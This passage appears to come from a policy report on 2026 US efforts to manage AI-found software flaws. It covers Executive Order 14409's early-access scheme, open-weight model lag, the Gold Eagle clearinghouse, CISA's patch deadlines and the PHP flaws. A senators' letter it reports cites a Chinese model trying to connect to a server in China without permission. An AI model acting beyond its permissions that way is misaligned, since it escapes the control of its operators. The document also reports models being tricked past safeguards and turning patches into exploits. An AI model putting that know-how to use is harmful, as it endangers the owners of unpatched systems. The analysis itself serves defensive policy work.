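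The more basic objection is that offensive operations don't patch vulnerable systems. Destroying one gang's servers leaves the flaw in a hospital's software open to every other gang. *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (Starks, 2026) quotes Cairncross as saying in September that AI had "dragged to the surface" problems neglected for decades, and that the United States and its allies were "buying time" to make their systems more secure. Buying time is probably the best argument for offensive operations, but its value depends on how system owners use the time. *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) notes that the strategy arrived amid deep cuts at CISA, the agency that helps those owners. The average patching delay in health care is more than sixteen months, and American operators would have to hold off every capable attacker for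 that long to cover it.

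## Executive Order 14409: early access to models with strong hacking ability

Offensive operations can give defenders more time, and so can letting them use the most capable AI models before attackers can. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that these organizations have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. President Trump set up a federal version of this arrangement with Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026.

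### From Mythos Preview to the order

According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the White House soon opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, in addition to the 50 that already had it. It cited national security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second reason suggests that federal agencies wanted the model for their own work and were competing for it with the companies the program was meant to help.

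In late April ONCD held two meetings on security concerns about Mythos Preview and other advanced models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that ONCD was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. CAISI's testing agreements with three more developers followed on May 5. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

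Trump then invited the heads of the largest technology companies to Washington for the signing of an AI order on May 21. In *Two hours that changed AI* (2026), Axios expected the order to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share new models with the government 90 days before release. Trump didn't sign it that day. He considered the draft too regulatory, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes the order he signed twelve days later as almost identical to the leaked draft, except that the 90 days had become 30.

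That is a two-thirds cut if both periods end at the same point, but the accounts of the draft don't make clear whether its 90 days ended when outside partners received the model or when the public did.

### How the scheme works

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up a scheme with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
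2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that description. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, whose early access is supposed to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

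The 30 days in the third step end when other partners get the model. (The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner.) The White House set no length for the partners' own period of access, so they could have the model for a day or for six months before the public does. Some press accounts wrongly tie the 30 days to the public release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) describes access "up to 30 days before release", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes previews "before they are released to the public".

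The threshold is based directly on hacking ability, as critics of Biden's compute threshold had wanted. But because the test is secret, a developer can't tell whether a model meets the threshold and has to ask. The order of steps is also a little unclear. The NSA has to judge a model before it counts as covered, yet the 30 days of access apply only to covered models. Presumably the developer gives the agency some access earlier or hands over its own test results.

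The order also does not specify what happens if the government finds that a model is dangerous. Section 3 gives agencies no power to delay a release. Under its last paragraph, the section cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order also makes agencies' access to a model subject to "appropriate" requirements on use, but does not limit that use to testing or defense. For up to 30 days, the NSA could therefore have a better tool for finding flaws than anyone outside the company that built it. Any flaws that officials kept secret under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would remain unpatched in the systems the scheme is supposed to protect.

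### The argument for a head start

In Executive Order 14409, the White House wrote only that advanced AI makes the nation stronger and introduces "new national security considerations", without predicting whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. But the early-access scheme depends on the assumption that the same ability helps both sides, so whoever has it first has the advantage. It also assumes that the government can influence who gets it first. America's AI Action Plan had made the defenders' advantage depend on their adopting AI tools, and under the order it also depends on their getting those tools before attackers do.

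Let H be the head start, the number of days between when partners get a model and when attackers get a comparable one. Let F be the number of days it takes to find a flaw and write the patch, and let I be the number of days owners take to install it. Owners are safe from attackers who use the comparable model to find the same flaw if F + I ≤ H.

Attackers could get such a model in several ways. They might steal it, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. They might also trick a closed model into helping them once it is on sale. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques for this failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models in their tests, though Anthropic has an interest in that result. The most predictable way is to wait for someone to release an open-weight model that is just as good.

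### How far open-weight models trail

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That was the gap for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The gap seems to be longer than the one in general ability, which has averaged four months since January, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

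Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its July estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test, described in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched a model released almost seven months before it. One network has about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to control it, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

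The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Attackers who wait for an open-weight model therefore get one that costs less to use and has safeguards they can remove.

AISI cautioned in July that its figures didn't show whether open models would repeat the large jump Mythos Preview made in April. Later evidence suggests that they have come close, but sources differ on how quickly. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as similarly capable to Mythos Preview, which would mean a lag of about four months. Epoch AI's estimate, counted back from August, places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic sells closed models and may be inclined to stress how dangerous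 open ones are, but the two also measured different things, since building a complete exploit is a single ability and Epoch AI's index combines several tests. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a Chinese model whose weights came out in November with an Anthropic model from June, a lag of about five months.

### When the head start is long enough

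Suppose the government gets a model on day 0 and uses its full 30 days, and partners get the model on day 30. Assume also that by day 60 a partner has found a flaw and the software's maker has released a patch, and that the developer releases the model to the public on day 60. The order doesn't set a date for the patch or the public release. If open-weight models trail the public release by six months, attackers can download a comparable model around day 240.

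The head start H is then 210 days. Finding the flaw and writing the patch takes 30 days, leaving owners 180 days to install it. The table uses the patching times given earlier, from Verizon's data and the former deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill. The last column shows the case where attackers can turn the patch into an exploit in two days with the models they already have.

| Owner | Days to install | Patched on | Attackers find the flaw with an open-weight model on day 240 | Attackers work backwards from the patch by day 62 |
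|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median in Verizon's data | 43 | day 103 | safe, with 137 days to spare | exposed for 41 days |
| Slow end of most industries | 90 | day 150 | safe, with 90 days to spare | exposed for 88 days |
| Health care average | 491 | day 551 | exposed for 311 days | exposed for 489 days |

The fourth column supports the scheme for most owners, and this result doesn't depend much on the lag. With a lag of only four months, the first two owners would still be safe, with 77 and 30 days to spare. With a seven-month lag, the hospital would still be exposed for 281 days. Open-weight models would have to trail by more than sixteen months for the hospital to be ready in time, so it would gain much more from faster patching than from a longer head start.

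The final column is less encouraging, because attackers need only a model that can read a patch and see what it fixes, even if it is weaker than the partners' model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox, a browser with 200 million users. They gave it security fixes that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords.

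In this experiment, no owner could have installed the update in time, because it didn't exist yet. A maker can reduce this danger by publishing the fix and shipping the update at the same time. How quickly the update is then installed depends on the product. A cloud company that runs its own software can install a patch everywhere within hours, and a browser that updates itself takes only a little longer. Medical equipment takes far longer. The head start therefore helps most with software whose makers control the updates.

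Early access also does nothing about flaws that the partners miss. Project Glasswing found 10,000 vulnerabilities, but nobody knows how many others remain in the same software.

The timeline also helps to judge the cut from 90 days to 30. With 90 days of federal access first, partners would have received the model on day 90 and the patch would have come out on day 120. If Chinese developers make progress at their own speed, regardless of when American companies release their models, the comparable open-weight model would still arrive on day 240. The ordinary owners would then have 60 fewer days to spare. The government lost testing time when Trump shortened the period, but companies and hospitals outside the government probably gained. (If open-weight developers mostly learn from models that are already on sale, a later release would delay them too, and this advantage would disappear.)

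How long partners have early access matters at least as much. In the only recent example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on June 26 at the government's request, and the administration agreed to a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That gave partners about twelve days, enough to find flaws but hardly enough for anyone to install the patches.

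### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House presented the framework to companies on August 4 but has kept the text private.

It is unclear exactly who has joined. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. But the White House announced no agreements after the meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so outsiders can't tell what each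 company has promised.

Nolan's sources described some of the framework's contents. It covers only models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mixed group of officials will review them. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, which partly addresses the worry about theft.

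The scheme is reportedly limited to closed models, although the order refers simply to "AI models". If so, the limit fits poorly with the argument that early access gives defenders a head start, because attackers get an open model on the same day as everyone else. The US government can't make a Chinese developer hand over a model early, but it could ask an American company that plans to publish its weights. According to Axios, the White House did discuss open models at the August meetings.

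Officials had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. As of early December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have publicly designated any model as a covered frontier model, though it may have done so in secret.

The framework is easy to confuse with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate document that Trump published on September 29. In the Accord, six companies made voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). When officials met the signatories on December 3, they announced dates for audits and internal controls (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), not for early access to models.

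### Objections and replies

Critics of the scheme disagree about whether it is too weak or too strong. The Congressional Research Service is concerned that it is too weak, because major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might not be enough to identify the risks. Several developers were already giving CAISI unreleased models, which partly answers the first concern. The concern about narrow definitions looks justified if the framework does exclude open models.

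Thirty days may be too short to test a new model thoroughly, particularly if the testers need to build new exercises. But the 30 days are only the government's part of the head start, and a longer federal period can leave others with less time.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments can no longer keep these abilities away from malicious users. That is probably right over a year or two, but "moot" seems too strong because five or six months gives an organization that patches in 43 days enough time to do so.

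The scheme could also favor the companies that officials choose. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefing could have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from both left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. However, developers outside the scheme face fewer obstacles to releasing a model, which may help them catch up.

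Choosing trusted partners raises a similar problem, since a bank with early access can secure its systems before its competitors. Officials have to choose, because giving the model to everyone would end the head start. They could reduce the unfairness by choosing mainly the makers of widely used software, whose patches protect all their customers. In another section of the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Most of these organizations, like the water utility described earlier, would benefit more if their suppliers had the model than if they had it themselves.

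The Center for American Progress adds that selecting partners in secret invites abuse. In its example, an administration gives early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't tell, because the list of partners is also secret.

Classifying the benchmark makes sense because it protects what the NSA knows and keeps developers from training their models to do badly on the test. Neither is a reason to classify the rules for choosing partners or handling a company's model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, would move oversight to a civilian agency, where people could see and question it. CAISI is such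 an agency, but officials reportedly told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). It has since published assessments of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

One objection is that the scheme is too strong and will turn into licensing. Before the signing, the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warned that any "regulatory choke point" would become a political tool for later administrations. It preferred that developers voluntarily share their models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new legal authority. After the signing, Just Security, an online legal journal, replied that the president couldn't lawfully create a licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

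On June 12, ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice it removed both models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved.

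None of this happened under the order's scheme, which the agencies hadn't finished designing. The ban on licensing in section 3 limits only how people may interpret that section. It doesn't stop the government from using its existing powers under other laws, including export controls. Just Security was right about the order, but the Center for American Progress better describes the developers' position. A company that has watched the government pull a competitor's models from the market will think carefully before refusing a "voluntary" request. TechTarget also questions whether such requests are voluntary for companies that want federal contracts.

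The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would also address the complaint that the order is weak, because developers could no longer decline.

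## Gold Eagle and the Super Intelligence Force: carrying out the 2026 policy

Early access to a powerful model helps defenders only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. In Executive Order 14409, President Trump created the early-access scheme and told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, six weeks after he signed the order. By then CISA had given federal agencies shorter deadlines for their most urgent patches. In October, the response to two flaws in the programming language PHP showed how quickly governments and companies could act when AI found dangerous ones.

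### How Gold Eagle is meant to work

The June order assigns the clearinghouse to the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA and CISA, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Open-source software groups and infrastructure companies also take part, but the government didn't name them at the launch, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, called "light on how it actually works". Some have since become known, including WaterISAC, the water utilities' information-sharing center, which said it was involved in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

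In a hypothetical example of the intended path, a bank's security team uses an AI model to find a flaw in an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. A water utility's control software uses the same library.

1. The participants coordinate their scanning, so that a second bank doesn't pay to search the same code.
2. The first bank submits its finding through VINCE, a reporting platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
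3. Software checks whether the flaw is real and merges the report with any others about the same flaw.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide how urgent it is.
5. The library's maintainers write a patch, perhaps with help from those engineers.
6. The clearinghouse tells the makers and owners of affected systems, including the utility, what to install.

Sorting reports with software could save a lot of labor. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each week and an analyst needs two hours for each. That is 2,000 hours a week, enough work for 50 full-time analysts. If software removes 90 percent of the reports as duplicates or mistakes, five analysts can handle the rest. But if AI then increases the number of reports tenfold, the clearinghouse needs 50 analysts again.

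Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. Because it can't compel anyone to act, a bank can keep a vulnerability it finds to itself, software maintainers can ignore a report, and a utility can leave a patch uninstalled.

In the launch announcement, the White House (2026) promised to "receive and patch" flaws faster and on a larger scale than ever before, using existing government powers and resources. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "a wartime footing". A month later, CISA described Gold Eagle more narrowly in an August 14 fact sheet, as "a software capability" for taking in, validating and removing duplicates from AI-assisted reports. The name therefore seems to refer to both the whole clearinghouse and its sorting software.

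### What remained undecided

SC Media reported that, at the launch, the administration hadn't specified who would run Gold Eagle from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. Some of these details emerged later. Treasury houses the clearinghouse with support from the other departments, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CISA said in August that it was helping to run it. By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* listed Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as its managers. It remains unclear from these accounts who sets priorities if Treasury wants a banking flaw fixed first and CISA is more worried about one in a power plant.

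CISA says the Gold Eagle software helps sort the reports that arrive in VINCE, an older reporting system, and that people with an ordinary vulnerability to report should keep using VINCE. A company under attack should still report the incident through the usual channels.

The government also supports two public catalogs of flaws: the CVE system, which gives each known flaw a standard number, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Gold Eagle may overlap with these less than it appears to, because they mostly serve people looking up flaws after disclosure, while Gold Eagle has to handle flaws that are still secret.

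The secrecy also creates a risk, because a database of serious, unpatched flaws would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service that stole it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" instead of going after a thousand software projects. Gold Eagle was already taking in vulnerabilities on launch day, when a senior White House official told reporters that its administrators were still creating a system for distributing them without leaks.

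The NSA's involvement may also worry researchers who find flaws. The agency breaks into foreign systems, so they might reasonably want to know whether it can use a flaw they report before the patch comes out. The White House announcement didn't address this. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* notes that the clearinghouse depends on industry trusting it enough to share.

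Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action when they share threat information, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Without renewal, the senior official said, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Wiley advised companies to consider whether contracts with the government could provide similar protection.

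### Whether the clearinghouse adds much

Cybersecurity Dive interviewed several specialists a month after the launch. The most dismissive was Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, who saw "no need for the government to step in" because companies were already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard had started similar projects in the preceding months.

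Other doubts concerned particular steps. Moussouris argued that scans can be coordinated only among participants, because other researchers will search whatever they like and report directly to the maintainers. She thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, called the concern about validation "a bit outdated" because organizations had become much better at telling real flaws from false ones as they gained experience with Mythos and similar models. He also expected most people to report a flaw to the software's maker first, and to the government only when it "needs national coordination".

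The shortage of analysts may be the most serious difficulty. Reports in VINCE go to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, and Moussouris said it lacks the funding for enough analysts to handle a program of this size. Reports could wait weeks or months. The institute says automation will analyze and rank them before its analysts see them, which helps as long as the number of reports doesn't grow faster than the software improves.

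The specialists were more positive about the last step, telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it. Lorenc called this "a really important role for the government". Unlike volunteer maintainers, officials know which industries criminals are currently targeting and what foreign states want to sabotage. They can also suggest other protections to owners of industrial equipment that can't be patched.

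Several of them thought Treasury was the wrong department to lead. Researchers and software makers have decades of experience with the coordination center and CISA, although Treasury has a plausible claim to the role because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Stamos instead wanted the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with industry. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at Homeland Security, also saw no clear need for a separate clearinghouse.

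Officials mainly reply that the volume of flaws found by AI is new. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters that Gold Eagle would work "at a speed and scale never seen before". This explains why the government needs more capacity, but not why a new body should provide it.

There is little evidence yet to settle the argument. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. In September, Poireault (2026) reported in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that CISA was moving to a new version of the reporting platform, called VINCE-NT. Moussouris had urged officials to record a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". As of early December, the government doesn't appear to have published how many flaws the clearinghouse has helped to fix, or how quickly.

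### Three days to patch

CISA has more power over federal agencies than Gold Eagle has over anyone. On June 10, eight days after Trump signed the order, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which gives agencies days instead of weeks to install the most urgent patches. CISA said the directive reflected priorities in the order.

The three-day deadline applies to flaws that meet all four of the directive's criteria, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*: the flaw is exposed to the internet, attackers are currently using it, they can automate the attack, and it gives them control of the system.

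CISA tried to free up time for this by letting agencies postpone other work. At one large agency it studied, only 1 percent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. If that agency had 10,000 open vulnerabilities, it would have to rush 100 and could put off 6,000. This trade is sensible as long as the ranking is right. An attacker who can't use the 100 may look for a usable one among the 6,000, and AI makes that search easier.

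Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, expected three-day deadlines to become frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. CISA soon began setting such deadlines. The first, in June, was for a flaw in a product from the software company Ivanti that let an outsider run commands with full control of the machine (SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability*).

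Agencies had 60 days to change their procedures and have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to fully meet the directive's timelines. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, gave cloud providers the same deadline to adopt matching rules. Those rules matter because agencies run much of their software on the providers' machines.

CISA has changed other practices to fit the directive. Kovacs (2026) reports in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* that the agency stopped publishing its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities on September 28. The bulletin's full list is less useful to staff who have to set most of those vulnerabilities aside.

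Industrial equipment remains a gap. In October a coalition urged CISA to write a directive for the government's own operational technology. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reported that government auditors said agencies hadn't taken security steps already required of them, and that hackers had targeted such equipment in attacks on the water sector that summer.

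### What officials said in September

Cairncross made his "buying time" remark at a security conference on September 10, during the administration's fullest account of the balance between attackers and defenders. He said governments had to secure their systems before the technology caught up with them, and called the race "an exponential equation" in which a side that falls behind finds it much harder to recover.

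Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes the number of serious flaws people find to double every six months, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, and that makers promptly fix 80 percent of them. The number left unfixed grows from 200 to 400 to 800, even though makers fix twice as many flaws each period. To keep it at 200, they would need to fix 90 percent in the second period and 95 percent in the third.

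The time Cairncross wanted to gain depends partly on keeping adversaries from getting American models. Starks noted that federal security agencies had accused Chinese AI companies that same week of illegally distilling American models. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and it can let a developer catch up without stealing the original.

Cairncross also argued that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" in finding flaws and writing code. It had exposed old ones, which he blamed on years of "under-resourcing and deprioritization of basic cyber hygiene". Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI official, took much the same view that week and said the solutions weren't new either. (In October, Nextgov reported that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach.)

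CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, agreed about the neglect but was more alarmed. He told the audience that without "very serious, very significant changes in quick succession" they would have to explain to their families why they hadn't done enough.

The officials are probably right that most of these weaknesses are old. But if the cause was a lack of money and staff, telling owners to return to the basics won't help those who still have neither. Cairncross didn't say at the conference who would pay.

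His claim that AI hasn't created new problems can apply only to software flaws. On September 29 he advised chief executives to find out which AI agents were running in their systems and supply chains, and what they were allowed to access. Few companies had to worry about that a few years earlier. In the same talk, reported in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026), he said that work to get AI models to infrastructure operators was "functioning well", but gave no figures for how many operators had them. He also wanted incentives to replace old systems that no longer receive updates, a need that became obvious three weeks later.

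### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language used on web servers to collect information and produce the pages visitors see. Roughly 70 percent of websites whose server language is known use it. In October 2026 the nonprofit PHP Foundation disclosed two vulnerabilities that could let an outsider take control of a website's server.

Most of the dates come from the foundation's own account, as reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

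| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The history of one flaw begins with an outside security audit, but PHP's developers can't agree on a fix |
| Earlier in 2026 | Reviewers use AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to examine PHP |
| August 11 | A researcher at the security company Calif reports both flaws, and fixing them becomes the security team's top priority |
| October 19–20 | Rumors spread online, and a video of a working attack circulates after Calif publishes it by mistake |
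| October 21 | The foundation releases the patches a day early, and governments and companies take websites offline to install them |
| October 29 | CISA's deadline for federal agencies |

OpenAI, which also found the flaws, said that to its knowledge "frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did". If so, this is close to what the White House hopes for. Defenders had a 71-day head start between the report and the patch, and used all of it to write and package the fix, because warning every website owner in advance would have warned attackers too.

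The head start ended early. According to the foundation, Chainguard had received the patch in confidence but published software containing it before the official release, so attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard didn't respond to The Record's request for comment. Its chief executive, Lorenc, had told Cybersecurity Dive two months earlier that he hoped the coordinators would work together well. The episode shows why it is so hard for Gold Eagle to distribute information without leaks, since every trusted recipient adds a chance of a mistake.

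The Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments were among those that took sites down, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit the flaws. But *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reported that many organizations had limited the risk and avoided massive harm. Security specialists used the name "Black October" for a month that also included data leaks and break-ins unrelated to PHP.

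CISA published an alert on October 21 calling for immediate patching. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA's binding deadline for agencies was Thursday, October 29. An agency that waited until then would have run vulnerable websites for eight days after the patch came out. Three-day deadlines probably can't prevent such delays if they begin only once CISA has evidence of exploitation. DiMolfetta noted that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

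The flaws strongly support Cairncross's argument about old neglect. PHP's maintainers had known about one of them for two years, but their small team was overworked and feared that a fix would break other software. The patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later, and the security research group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive one. One scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to get updates.

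AI did make the flaw more dangerous, though. The faulty code had not changed, but a weakness that people could tolerate in 2024 had become an emergency by 2026. The maintainers had delayed partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to run commands on a server. The security company Wiz said that exploiting the flaws took complex technical work, which AI helped researchers do.

Gold Eagle has no part in Greig's account. Researchers reported the flaws directly to PHP's team, as Lorenc and Moussouris had expected.

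### "Not keeping pace"

Senators Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, were more pessimistic. In a letter of November 17, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), they wrote that AI was rapidly making it easier to find and exploit software weaknesses, and that "our defenses are not keeping pace".

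The senators cited four recent developments, which support this to varying degrees. The PHP flaws are the strongest evidence, although the senators didn't mention that defenders found them first. Second, major banks have found unauthorized AI agents in customers' accounts. In some cases the banks can't tell whether the customer sent the agent, so some of this activity may be customers using AI in ways the bank hasn't approved. The third was a series of breaches at Japanese companies, which the senators linked to AI without giving evidence of how attackers had used it. Finally, they cited a test in which the AI company Cohere found that a Chinese model had tried to connect to a server in China without permission. The senators acknowledged that this didn't prove malicious intent, and it offers little evidence about whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

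Their argument about patching is better. They wrote that even when a fix exists, testing and installing it across connected systems "can take weeks or months". AI can shorten the time attackers need without speeding up that work.

The senators and Cairncross disagree less than their wording suggests, because the United States can have the best models while many of its hospitals run software with known flaws. Cairncross was talking mainly about the country's lead in AI and the time it provides, and the senators were talking about banks, hospitals and utilities that haven't yet used that time.

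Cantwell and Rounds asked for a national "grand challenge" in which government and industry would use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software. Participants would have to show that AI can cut the time from discovering a critical vulnerability to "effective protection". This goes further than DARPA's contest, where measurement stopped once a patch passed its tests. NIST would develop independent ways to measure the speed and reliability of the fixes, and CISA would help infrastructure owners adopt the tools. The senators also wanted security standards for the AI agents that do this work, because they can also introduce dangerous code or exceed their instructions.

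They wrote that the country lacked "a coordinated national strategy" for this. The White House had published a national cyber strategy eight months earlier.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In their letter to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the senators asked for action from the "Super Intelligence Task Force". This appears to be the Super Intelligence Force that the administration announced in October. Their writing to Clayton suggests that he helps lead it.

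CISA was absent from the announcement. The senators asked the force to bring in CISA, NIST, AI developers, infrastructure operators and the national laboratories, so they evidently thought these organizations weren't yet working together through the force. An intelligence official is well placed to judge what foreign hackers can do, but getting a patch onto a hospital's machines requires the kind of contacts CISA has with infrastructure owners.

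The first publicly reported deadlines from Trump's AI task force, on December 3, concerned audits and internal controls at AI companies. These measures may make the models safer, but they don't fix flaws in other people's software.

The force's name follows Trump's September order, which made "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI. In a federal document, the term can now refer to a program that sorts vulnerability reports, so a warning about "superintelligence-enabled attacks" may express no more alarm than one about AI-enabled attacks did a year earlier. The senators used the new term only in the task force's name and wrote "AI" everywhere else.

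### Leadership and staff

Cairncross's departure, reported in November, matters for the clearinghouse because the National Cyber Director is one of the six officials responsible for it. He was also the main public advocate of Gold Eagle and the early-access scheme. ONCD doesn't operate networks, so it relies heavily on its director's influence in the White House.

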